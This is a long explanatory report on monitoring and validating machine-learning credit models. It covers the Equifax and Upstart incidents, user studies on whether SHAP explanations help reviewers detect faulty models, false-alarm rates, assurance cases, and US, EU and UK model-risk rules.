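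The CFPB's order, *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*, covered both the errors and Equifax's handling of consumer disputes, and included a $15 million penalty. Equifax paid another $725,000 to settle with New York's attorney general over the wrong scores and agreed to tighten its rules for changing code, according to Orrick's *New York AG obtains $725K settlement from CRA* (2025). In August 2026 it agreed to pay $100 million to settle a class action. The court has given preliminary approval, and Gibbs Mura's *Landmark $100 Million Settlement Reached in Equifax Credit Score Misreporting Class Action* reports that the final hearing is on 22 January 2027. Equifax denies any wrongdoing.

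### Upstart's cautious model

Upstart runs an online lending platform that uses machine learning to assess borrowers for banks and investors. In the third quarter of 2025, it received over 2 million applications, more than 30% more than in the previous quarter, but the share that became loans fell from 23.9% to 20.6%. Upstart's executives said in the *UPST Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) that the model had responded to signs of economic stress in July and August by approving fewer people, charging higher rates and sometimes offering smaller loans.

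The executives described this as both a success and a mistake. Chief executive Dave Girouard said the system was behaving as designed but was "maybe overreacting". Paul Gu, the chief technology officer, said that in hindsight one could call it "a bit of a false negative", and attributed part of the reaction to sampling error. The company reported that its borrowers were repaying well.

Sampling error is a serious problem for any model that has to respond quickly. If 3% of borrowers typically miss a payment, chance alone will move the rate among 10,000 loans between about 2.7% and 3.3%. Among 500 loans to one type of borrower, the range is about 1.5% to 4.5%. A model that adjusts to every rise will often tighten lending in response to chance, while one that waits for more data will respond late to a real downturn. Upstart said it had developed ways to halve this measurement error and expected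 the resulting unwanted swings in its conversion rate to fall by about half.

The company did not say when it first noticed the problem. A chart of approvals or average predicted risk would have shown the change in lending within days or weeks, without explanation methods. Attributions could have helped find the reason. Gu noted that the mix of applicants also affects conversion, and that Upstart had been marketing to people who were somewhat less likely to be approved. A lender in this position needs to know how much of the fall comes from changes in the mix of applicants and how much from the model's adjustment for the economy.

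Suppose a lender's economic adjustment adds 0.2 to every applicant's log-odds. An applicant with a predicted risk of 9% now gets 10.8%, and a lender with a 10% cut-off declines her although nothing in her record has changed. If the lender treats the adjustment as a feature and keeps its old reference, the adjustment gets an attribution of 0.2 for every applicant, and the attributions of the other features do not change. If the lender updates the reference, the adjustment's attribution falls to zero and the chart no longer shows the cause. The chart also omits the cause if the lender explains only the underlying model and applies the adjustment afterwards. Upstart has not published enough about its system to show which of these cases would apply.

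Even a perfect attribution chart could not show whether the model's higher risk estimates were accurate. The lender needs repayment data to check them. Among 1,000 approved borrowers with a true default risk of 5%, about 50 would be expected to default, but the adjusted model would predict about 60. A difference that small could easily be chance. With 10,000 borrowers the error would be clear, but only after the loans had matured. Early repayments could help reveal it sooner. Upstart has about 105,000 payments due each day, though only from applicants it approved.

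Investors reacted before they had this evidence. Upstart arranged about $2.9 billion in loans that quarter, less than the $3.3 billion analysts had expected, and its shares fell by 14.8%, according to American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025). One analyst called the company's explanation confusing.

### Why so few failures become public

These cases are too few to show how well any monitor works, and neither company mentions attributions in its account. The cases also became public for reasons unrelated to model monitoring. An anonymous source told a trade publication about Equifax's error before the company announced it. Upstart had to explain to investors why it had made fewer loans than they expected. A lender whose model slowly became less accurate but that still met its financial targets would have faced no similar pressure to explain.

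Lenders also have good reasons to keep quiet about model failures. In April 2026, a shareholder sued Upstart, alleging that it had hidden its model's tendency to overreact. The complaint closely follows what executives had said on the November call, according to The D&O Diary's *Lending Platform Hit with AI-Related Securities Suit* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Lending Platform Upstart Sued Again Over AI Performance on Risks* (2026) counts it as at least the second such suit over the company's risk models. No court has ruled on the allegations, but a lender's lawyers could reasonably conclude that explaining a failure in detail is legally risky.

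Competition is another reason. FinRegLab reports that some companies that sell credit models limit what they tell even the banks using them, to protect their intellectual property. A detailed account of a failure would reveal which features a model uses and how it responds to them, which would be useful to competitors and fraudsters.

The public record also tends to leave out successful monitoring. If a bank's attribution monitor caught a broken data feed on the first morning, there would be no lawsuit, regulator's order or missed forecast for outsiders to find. Researchers would need banks' internal alarm records, including false alarms, to learn how often monitors catch such failures.

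## Whether people reading explanations notice a faulty model

A monitor can raise an alarm by itself, but a person has to work out what it means. When a model relies on a feature unexpectedly, there is often no alarm, and a reviewer has to spot the problem in a feature ranking. If a collections field tops the ranking, the lender is protected only if the reviewer realises the field should not be there and stops the launch. Researchers have tested how often people do this by giving them models with known faults.

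### Data scientists and planted faults

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave 11 machine-learning staff at a large technology company some US census records, a model that predicted who earned over $50,000, and an explanation tool. Five participants used SHAP on boosted trees. The other six used an additive model, whose curves they could read directly. The researchers built six common problems into the task:

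| Problem | How it appeared | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Age replaced by the average, 38, for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Three different names for federal employees | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Education recorded in two columns | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary groups | Working hours cut into four wide bands | 3 of 11 |
| Old data | Records from 1994, to be used today | 10 of 11 |
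| Too little evidence | A request to improve the model from 20 errors | 8 of 11 |

Most participants noticed the last two, which take little skill in reading charts to spot. Together, participants noticed the four faults in the data itself 11 times out of a possible 44.

The missing ages are the problem most like one a lender would face. Only high earners had their ages replaced with 38, so predicted income jumped at exactly that age. The researchers asked each participant directly about age and income and counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as a success, yet seven people missed the problem. One participant said of the jump, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and decided it made sense. On average, participants rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

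In a follow-up survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience, about half saw charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared most important. They had less confidence in the model than those who saw the real charts, but were about as willing to deploy it. Few in either group mentioned suspicion. The model was about 90% accurate, and some participants cited its performance figures. But it had learned from the same faulty data as in the first part of the study, so even the real charts gave reasons for suspicion. People read the additive model's charts more accurately than SHAP's, and were more sceptical of the model when the names on those charts were rearranged. This is a reason to prefer readable models even when SHAP describes a complex model correctly.

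Neither part of the 2020 study had a group without explanation tools, so it could not show whether the tools helped. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues added such a group in *Interpretability Gone Bad* (2024). They divided 119 practitioners into five groups and gave them the census task with the missing ages and redundant education columns. One group got a model without ready-made explanations. The other four got static charts or interactive tools, based on either SHAP or an additive model.

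People with static charts spent a fifth as much time on the task as people without them, and their answers about the data and model were 17% less accurate. Interactive tools did not solve the problem and took more effort to use. Accurate answers tended to come from people who were less confident and more sceptical.

The group without charts could still produce explanations, because the researchers gave it code for ranking the features and hints about how to produce other explanations. It therefore spent some of its extra time programming. The experiment compares explanations people were given with those they had to produce themselves, and it suggests that people think harder about an analysis when they have to do it themselves.

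### Following a model into a large mistake

A reviewer can also understand a model well and still follow it when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 members of the US public estimated apartment prices, most of them with a model's help. Some participants saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions, which were the same for both groups.

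The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, however many bedrooms the apartment had. A one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms therefore got $700,000 more than one with a single bathroom, which is far too much. Anyone who could see the formula had the information needed to spot this mistake, but they corrected it less than people who could not see it:

| Experiment | Participants | Did people who saw the formula correct the mistake less? |
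|---|---|---|
| New York prices | 1,250 | Yes |
| Typical US prices | 750 | Yes |
| Own estimate first, then the model's | 999 | No significant difference |
| No warning about unusual apartments | 397 | Yes |
| Warning about unusual apartments | 403 | No significant difference |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers in the formula distracted people from the odd apartment. A warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual improved people's estimates whether or not they could see the formula. Some banks already monitor for unusual combinations of values, and a lender could use such monitors to generate similar warnings without any explanation method.

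While these participants judged single predictions, *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) asked 54 people to judge whole models. They played quality testers at a company selling software that recognises dog breeds. They saw photographs, the model's answers and maps of the pixels that mattered to those answers, then rated from 1 to 5 whether the company should sell the model.

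The median rating was 3 or 4 for a sound model, depending on the type of map, and 1 or 2 for a model trained on wrongly labelled images. Participants said they rejected the second model mainly because its answers were wrong, not because of the maps. A third model, which had learned to rely on the background, got a median of 2 or 3. Most participants noticed that its maps did not highlight what they expected, but some still recommended it. The maps made people suspicious, but less decisively than wrong answers did.

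A credit reviewer cannot spot wrong answers as the testers could when a model mistook a poodle for a beagle, because an application does not show that a predicted default risk of 5% should have been 10%. Until borrowers repay or default, the reviewer has to rely on the kind of evidence that the testers found less convincing. The researchers' later experiments with planted hospital tags and blurred backgrounds also cast doubt on whether people could find such faults.

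### Fraud analysts and credit cases

The newer study *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), led by the fraud-detection company Feedzai, comes closer to financial practice. It collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, five of them professional fraud analysts. The cases came from five data sets, including two on credit and one of real card payments. Reviewers saw the applicant's or customer's data and the model's score, usually with the four largest attributions and short written reasons, and decided whether the case was a risk. The study compared eight versions of SHAP against giving no explanation.

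No version made the decisions significantly more accurate, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a useful effect. If reviewers were right 75% of the time without explanations, the results for the best-scoring version would be consistent with accuracy anywhere from about 71% to 84%.

Three versions clearly raised reviewers' confidence, increasing the odds of a higher confidence rating by about 50% to 60%. One was the conditional version, which accounts for correlations between features. The version closest to interventional SHAP, which Oliveira e Silva and colleagues call marginal, raised the odds by only 11%, well within the margin of error. Their claim that explanations "consistently" increased confidence is therefore too strong.

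Reviewers' accuracy depended most on the model's score. The odds of a correct decision fell by 81% with each one-unit increase in the score's error, on the study's scale. Some of these cases may have been hard for people and models alike, but the result is also consistent with reviewers following a wrong score. The study does not report whether explanations strengthened or weakened this relationship.

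The reviewers were looking for risky cases, not faulty models. Still, these results give little support to the idea that staff who look more closely at borderline applications, as they do at many lenders, would notice when a model starts to go wrong. Some regulators have doubts too. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board consider overall accountability more important than having a person in the loop.

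### Applicants who contest wrong data

Applicants know things about themselves that no monitor can check. If an applicant's file wrongly lists a debt in collections, she can recognise the error at once, even if it affects too few people to change the population stability index (PSI). Applicants can therefore catch errors that monitoring misses, though how well they do so depends partly on what the lender tells them.

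The UK's Financial Conduct Authority published an experiment on this with 8,860 adults. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, asked them to imagine being the applicant in five lending decisions and to accept or challenge each one. One group saw a list of all the data available to the algorithm. A second saw only the features it used, with their importance and direction. A third saw a combination of the two, and a fourth also saw the exact decision rule. The table gives the share of people who judged each decision correctly, and the share who felt confident about challenging a wrong one:

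| | All data | Features used | Combination | Combination and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct approval | 96% | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Correct rejection | 94% | 95% | 93% | 93% |
| Rejection based on wrong data | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Rejection based on one feature alone | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Rejection that ignored a relevant feature | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| Felt confident | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |

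Every style of explanation worked well when the fault was wrong data, a debt collection account that did not exist. The styles differed when the algorithm's reasoning was faulty. In one case, the algorithm considered only an applicant's debt collection accounts and rejected her, although she had an income of £180,000 and was using 11% of her credit. Of the people who saw the full rule, 41% accepted this decision, compared with 23% of those who saw only the list of data. Belton and colleagues suggest that people shown the rule checked whether the algorithm had followed it, not whether it was a good rule, but they did not design the experiment to test this.

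The result agrees with the apartment experiments that seeing how a model works can make people less likely to question it. It also extends this finding to credit and shows that the harm depends on the type of fault. People were again more confident with the explanations that made them less accurate overall.

Real applicants would probably catch fewer errors than the participants, who knew that the algorithm could make mistakes, earned money for correct answers, and could compare the true profile with the data the algorithm had used. A declined applicant usually gets only reason codes. If the code is "too many recent enquiries", she cannot tell that the lender counted six when she made two. A lender that wants applicants to find errors should therefore tell them the values it used. Even then, applicants who benefit from an error have little reason to complain.

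Even with the experiment's high success rate, most complaints could be mistaken. Suppose a lender declines 10,000 people and 1% of the decisions are based on wrong data. If 92% of those 100 applicants complain, along with 6% of the other 9,900, the lender gets 92 justified complaints and 594 unjustified ones. But the lender can sort the complaints by the disputed field. If the unjustified complaints are spread evenly over 20 fields, each field gets about 30. If a single broken data feed caused all the real errors, the field it supplies would get about 122, far more than any other.

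### Whether trained validators would do better

Bank validators may be better than these participants, especially members of the public, at noticing a faulty model, but the evidence is mixed. Validators know credit data, have weeks to examine a model, follow a checklist, and have to defend their conclusions to colleagues and regulators.

Experience alone seems to be an unreliable safeguard. In Kaur and colleagues' 2020 survey, more experienced data scientists were less inclined to trust scrambled charts, but in the 2024 experiment, prior experience with machine learning or explanation tools did not protect people from the same mistakes. In the Feedzai study, the professional analysts worked faster than the other reviewers on most cases but were not significantly more accurate. However, the study included only five analysts, and most of the data sets were outside their field.

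Training may help if it covers the tool itself. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) describes interviews with ten practitioners who used a new explanation tool. Most could use it to answer questions, but some struggled with basic ideas such as how common each outcome was before the model used any data. The study concludes that even experienced people need a well-designed tutorial.

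The evidence that checklists and more time help people notice faults is more encouraging, though indirect. The warning in the apartment experiment helped by telling people what to look at, as a checklist item would. Asking people for their own estimate first also seemed to help, and the practitioners who had to produce their own explanations spent longer and did better. The researchers who studied operating times at two hospitals had time to follow up a strange plot, and traced it to a broken link in the records system. But they had invented the method they used, and there is no count of the faults they missed.

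A validator could apply these lessons by writing down the expected direction of each important feature's effect before seeing any attributions, and then explaining every departure. A useful checklist would also include a check for sudden jumps at a single value, which would have caught the missing ages. But a checklist works only for faults that someone thought to include.

None of these experiments gave bank validators a faulty credit model along with their usual checklist and deadline. A lender can run that test itself by planting faults in copies of its models and mixing the faulty copies with sound models. It would need a fair number of planted faults, because if its validators found eight out of ten, their true detection rate could still be anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

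### How false alarms use up attention

Validators examine a model for weeks before launch, but monitoring staff have to deal with alarms every month, and most of those alarms may be false. If $\pi$ is the share of checks in which there is a real fault, $d$ the chance that the monitor detects it, and $f$ the chance of an alarm when nothing is wrong, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

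Take an invented lender that checks 100 models every month. In a year it makes 1,200 checks, and 12 of them, or 1%, coincide with a real fault. It can choose a sensitive threshold, which detects 75% of faults and raises a false alarm in 4% of the other checks, or a strict one, for which the figures are 50% and 1%. Its staff have time to investigate 20 alarms properly:

| | Sensitive threshold | Strict threshold |
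|---|---|---|
| Real faults that raise an alarm | 9 | 6 |
| False alarms | 48 | 12 |
| Share of alarms that are real | About 1 in 6 | About 1 in 3 |
| Real faults among the alarms investigated | About 3 | 6 |

The sensitive monitor detects more faults, but staff find fewer with it because they cannot tell in advance which 20 of its 57 alarms to investigate. Its threshold also creates about a one in six chance that ten alarms in a row are all false. Someone who has explained away ten alarms may look less carefully at the eleventh, and an attribution chart makes it easy to find another innocent explanation, such as a new advertising channel.

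Staff may also investigate an alarm without recognising the fault. If they recognised faults at the rate the data scientists recognised the missing ages, 4 in 11, they would identify about two of the six real faults flagged under the strict threshold.

Setting thresholds from the normal variation in a model's attributions reduces alarms caused by chance, but not those caused by real, harmless changes in applicants. Requiring a PSI alarm and an attribution alarm together does not help much with these either, because both monitors use the same applications and a harmless change can set off both. Complaints from applicants are a more independent check. If the attributions for missed payments shift in the same month that many more people dispute their missed payments, a broken data feed is a much more likely cause than a new advertising channel, and that alarm should be investigated first.

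## The difference between explaining a model and assuring its reliability

Suppose a reviewer finds missed payments and utilisation at the top of a SHAP ranking, agrees that both should raise the risk of default, and approves the model. She has learned something about how the model works. Assurance requires more, namely enough evidence to rely on the model for a stated use, within stated limits. To get from her ranking to that conclusion, she needs four premises:

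1. The attributions correctly describe how the model reaches its predictions.
2. They cover the applicants who matter.
3. The reasons they show are sound.
4. A model with sound reasons will go on predicting well.

The argument fails if any premise is false. If she is 90% sure of each, her confidence in all four together should be about 66% if they are independent, and could be as low as 60% if they are not.

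### Where the argument can fail

Whether attributions describe a model correctly depends on what one wants to know about it. SHAP values don't always show how a small change in one feature would affect the prediction, but in the US credit bureau test, most SHAP lists included features that affected the predictions.

Even a perfect description of the model may leave out part of the lender's decision. If the lender rejects everyone with less than a year of credit history before the model scores them, no attribution will include that rule. To support the first premise, the lender has to change the listed features and confirm that the predictions change, and trace some real decisions from the application to the letter sent to the applicant.

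Covering every kind of applicant is difficult because people can read only a few explanations. If a fault affects 1% of applicants, a validator who reads 200 randomly chosen explanations has a 13% chance of seeing no affected case. If it affects 0.1%, the chance is 82%. To be 95% sure of including at least one affected case, she would need about 300 explanations for the more common fault and 3,000 for the rarer one, and she would still have to recognise the fault. She can improve her chances by deliberately choosing cases, such as applicants with short files, missing values or predictions close to the cut-off. No sample can include kinds of applicant that have not applied yet, so the lender also has to state which applicants the model is approved for.

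Reviewers often judge a reason by whether it seems plausible, which can lead them to accept a faulty reason or reject a sound one. Most of the data scientists who looked at the jump in income at age 38 did not notice the fault behind it. At Intuit, the low default rate among businesses with a zero in one column looked odd but was real.

A model can also give a plausible reason the wrong weight. In the two-feature scorecard, each missed payment adds 0.8 to the log-odds. Suppose a training error had doubled this to 1.6. Missed payments would still be the main reason for declining the applicant and would raise his predicted risk, as expected, but that risk would be 73.1% instead of 35.4%. A reviewer who checked only the ranking of the reasons and the direction of their effects would approve both versions. To find out which version is right, the lender needs to know how often such borrowers default.

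The least secure premise is that sound reasons will keep predicting well. Someone who has used up her credit has less to fall back on if she loses her job, so high credit use should predict default for longer than an accidental correlation with a brand of phone. But that supports trusting the ranking of applicants more than the estimated level of their risk. The 2006 model in the Experian study, for example, kept its top five features and its AUC while it underestimated defaults in 2008. In the hospital study, the type of heart operation was a sound reason to predict a long stay in the operating room until the operation became quicker.

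### The claims and their evidence

Safety engineers call a structured argument that connects each claim about a system to its evidence an *assurance case*. For a credit model, it would have to support at least six claims:

| Claim | Evidence required | Part explanations play |
|---|---|---|
| The model is accurate now | AUC and error on the latest matured loans, including some the model would have declined | Help find the cause of a poor result |
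| It is calibrated in each segment | Predicted and actual defaults for each product and type of applicant | Suggest which segments to check |
| It is stable under stress | Out-of-time tests that include a downturn, and losses under assumed rises in risk | Show which features would move predictions most |
| The data feeds are correct | Daily test files, counts of blank fields, comparison with the source | Show which faults matter most to predictions |
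| It uses no indefensible feature | A record of when and how each field is filled, and tests for proxies | Identify suspects for investigation |
| The lender will detect a decline in time | Trials with planted faults, measured delays and false alarm rates | Give early notice of applicant shift, but not of a pure relationship shift |

Explanations matter most for the claim about indefensible features, but they are only the start of an investigation. Attributions cannot replace loan outcomes in testing the claims about accuracy and calibration.

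A lender can't fully prove that its model is accurate now because loan outcomes are delayed, so its latest complete results describe loans it made about a year ago. An honest claim of accuracy would include the date of those loans and what the lender has checked since.

Calibration by segment matters because errors can cancel out. Suppose a model predicts a 5% default rate for two equally large groups, and the true rates are 8% for applicants with short credit histories and 2% for everyone else. The overall rate is 5%, which matches the prediction. With 100 matured loans to people with short histories, the lender would expect eight defaults, but a group with a true rate of 5% would produce eight or more about 13% of the time. The lender would need nearly 500 such loans for a good chance of detecting the difference. For small segments, it may have to pool several years of loans or admit that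 calibration is unproven.

To test stability under stress, the lender has to make assumptions about the economy and estimate the resulting losses. Suppose the lender earns $100 on a loan if the borrower repays and loses $600 if she defaults, so it breaks even at a default risk of 14.3%. With a 10% cut-off, every approved loan looks profitable. If a recession doubled everyone's risk, loans with a predicted risk above 7.1% would lose money on average. The lender could decide in advance to lower the cut-off to 7% if unemployment rises by a set amount.

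The outcome delay also affects how much damage a lender could suffer before it can see a problem in its results. A lender that makes 5,000 loans a month will make 60,000 in the year it takes one month's loans to mature. If 10% of them default instead of the predicted 5%, the lender will have 3,000 unexpected defaults. Limiting a new model to 1,000 loans a month would reduce this to 600, even without better monitoring.

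### The US guidance of April 2026

US bank regulators also treat understanding a model and checking its results as different tasks. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, describes three components of validation.

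Conceptual soundness concerns the model's design, assumptions and data. For some models, the agencies suggest examining the underlying theory. For others, they say that interpretability measures or comparisons with other models may be more practical. A bank can therefore assess conceptual soundness with explanations or with another method.

Outcomes analysis compares predictions with what happened. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, clients, data or markets change. The agencies do not mention interpretability measures under either. A bank can still monitor attributions, but a good explanation of the model does not remove the need to check its results. SR 11-7 had the same three parts, and the consultancy Management Solutions (2026) describes the basic structure as unchanged.

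The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also be relevant to a smaller bank whose models are unusually widespread or complex. The guidance is not enforceable, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it. The agencies can still act if poorly managed model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices.

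The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing, and leaves each bank to choose suitable controls. It covers other AI models, so it applies to a boosted-tree underwriting model but not to a language model that a bank prompts for a probability of repayment. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that bankers must now resolve many questions about AI themselves. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said the agencies would soon ask for information on banks' use of AI. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models.

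If a bank has to use a model before validation is complete, the agencies suggest limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. They wrote this for models of all kinds, but it suits lending particularly well. A new credit model is always partly unvalidated, because nobody can know how its first live loans will turn out.

### Validating the explanation tool

The Federal Reserve and the other agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. SHAP software arguably fits this definition, although the agencies do not mention SHAP. They also expect banks to validate the products they buy, even when the vendor keeps its code or data secret. A bank that relies on a vendor's explanation tool therefore has good reason to validate the tool separately from the credit model.

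A lender can first test the explanation tool on a case where it knows the right answer. For the declined applicant on the two-feature scorecard, the tool should return 1.0 for utilisation and 1.4 for missed payments. The lender needs to check each value as well as the total, which would still be 2.4 if the software had swapped the names of the two columns. The lender can also add a column that the model doesn't use. The version of SHAP that ignores correlations should give that column exactly zero.

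Some tools estimate Shapley values from a random sample of orders, because a model with hundreds of features has too many orders to try all of them. This adds noise, which is easy to calculate for a model as small as the scorecard. When predictions are probabilities, missed payments have the larger Shapley value for the declined applicant, but in the order where utilisation comes second, it contributes 18.6 points and missed payments only 12.1. A tool that averaged ten randomly drawn orders would wrongly rank utilisation first about 5% of the time, while one that averaged 100 would almost never do so. The lender can detect such noise by running the tool several times on the same applicants.

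A lender should also keep a fixed set of test applicants and rerun the explanations of their scores after every change to the explanation software, the reference data or the grouping of features into reasons. If the attributions change while the model stays the same, the explanation tool caused the change.

These tests show whether the tool calculates attributions correctly and consistently. A lender that wants to use the tool to detect faults also needs to know the tool's detection and false alarm rates. The lender can estimate these with planted faults, as it would for its validators. Comparing two SHAP tools is a weaker test because both may miss the same faults.

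### Why applicants need reasons

US lenders must tell declined applicants the main reasons for the decision. These reasons can help an applicant correct an error in her file, see what she could change, or recognise possible discrimination. None of these purposes requires the model to predict defaults accurately.

If a recession doubled everyone's risk, the declined applicant's notice would still correctly list his missed payments and high utilisation as the reasons for his rejection, but the model's estimate of his risk would be far too low.

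A notice can also mislead when the model works perfectly, because some of the choices behind the notice have no effect on the prediction. If the lender compares the declined applicant with the average applicant, the main reason for the decline is his missed payments. Suppose the lender instead compares him with its best customers, who use 5% of their credit on average and have missed no payments. Utilisation now contributes 2 × (0.90 − 0.05) = 1.7 and missed payments contribute 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, so utilisation becomes the main reason. His predicted risk is still 35.4%. Either comparison may be defensible, but a lender that chose a poor one would send misleading notices.

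*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. To do that, an applicant needs specific reasons and the data the lender used about her, whereas a validator assessing the model's reliability needs patterns across thousands of applicants, including the approved ones. A lender that complies with the duty to give reasons has therefore not shown that its model is reliable, though the disputes that follow may reveal faults in the data.

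### Rules in Europe and elsewhere

The EU's AI Act also deals with reliability and explanation separately. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, which brings several duties:

| Article | Duty | Who has the duty |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Appropriate and consistent accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life | Provider of the system |
| 72 | Collecting and analysing performance data after sale, under a written plan | Provider of the system |
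| 86 | Explaining the system's role and the main elements of a decision to a person it adversely affects | Organisation using the system |

A lender that builds and uses its own scoring model has all three duties. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 15* requires the provider to declare how accurate the system is and how that accuracy was measured, but it sets no minimum and does not specify a metric. A provider could therefore declare only an AUC and leave out that the model is poorly calibrated.

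The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* allows banks to build the new monitoring into their existing arrangements under financial services law. A company that only sells scoring models has a harder task, because its customers hold the repayment records. The article addresses this by including customer-provided data in the monitoring.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the start date of the high-risk requirements for credit scoring to 2 December 2027. A system already in use by then is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A credit model launched in 2025 could therefore remain exempt for years, even though older models have had more time to decline. That will depend largely on whether routine retraining counts as a significant change.

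Lenders also lack most of the technical detail. According to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management. The Commission has until 2 September 2027, three months before the rules apply to credit scoring, to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans.

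*Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for the right to an explanation. But this right covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions that classify credit scoring as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so applicants may not be able to rely on Article 86 before then. The article also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, and data protection law gives people some rights to information about automated decisions.

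The UK's main rules on model risk are the five principles in the Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS1/23* (2023), which took effect in May 2024 for banks with permission to use their own models to calculate regulatory capital. The principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and ways to limit model risk. Banks may consider a model's explainability when they assess its complexity, so a model that is hard to explain may face closer scrutiny. Many smaller lenders are outside these principles, and smaller lenders are mostly outside the US guidance too, but the EU's rules on credit scoring apply regardless of a lender's size.

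In *Managing explanations* (Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute, September 2025), Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues warn that explanation methods can be inaccurate, unstable and misleading. They would still let banks use some complex models that are hard to explain, if the models perform better and the banks have adequate safeguards. One safeguard they discuss for capital models is a floor that limits how far a model can reduce a bank's required capital, even if nobody notices that the model is wrong.

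The Monetary Authority of Singapore reviewed practices at selected banks for its December 2024 paper, *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management*. The paper discusses explainability alongside data management, robustness, fairness and monitoring. In November 2025, the Authority proposed guidelines for financial institutions, including controls over the whole life of an AI system.

### How much weight to give explanations

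Some people think a model should be used only if it can be explained. The best reason is that ordinary tests miss some faults. For example, a model that relies on a leaked collections field will do very well on test data that contain the same leak, so someone has to check what the model is using. An explanation also gives the person responsible for the model something specific to defend.

SHAP can rank the inputs of almost any model, so a rule that only required an explanation would exclude very few. The rule would need a standard that models can fail. For example, a lender could require its validators to find most of the faults planted in copies of the model. It could also require a model that people can read directly, often with little loss of accuracy.

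Others consider testing sufficient. They can point out that default counts measure what the lender needs to know, and that people who were shown explanations often became more confident without becoming more accurate. Testing also avoids the question of whether an attribution is faithful. The case for relying on testing alone is strongest where outcomes arrive quickly, as they did at the hospital. A lender has to wait to see which borrowers default, and its test data may not include a recession. A model can also pass every accuracy test while relying on a proxy for a protected trait.

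Treating explanation as one control among several avoids relying too heavily on either method, and the US guidance and the papers from the Bank for International Settlements and Singapore all come close to this position. But several controls can give false comfort if they depend on the same data. Suppose each of three controls misses 30% of faults. If they fail independently, only 2.7% of faults escape all three. If a faulty data feed makes them miss the same faults, the figure could be as high as 30%. The Federal Reserve makes a similar point about groups of models that rely on common data or assumptions.

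A list of controls can also omit what would make the lender stop. The lender can decide this before launch. For a model that predicts a 5% default rate, the lender might agree to tighten lending if more than 30 of the first 400 matured loans default. This rule would trigger about 1% of the time if the model were well calibrated, and about 94% of the time if the true default rate were 10%. The lender can apply the rule without explaining the model, but if it triggers, attributions could help the lender work out what to repair.
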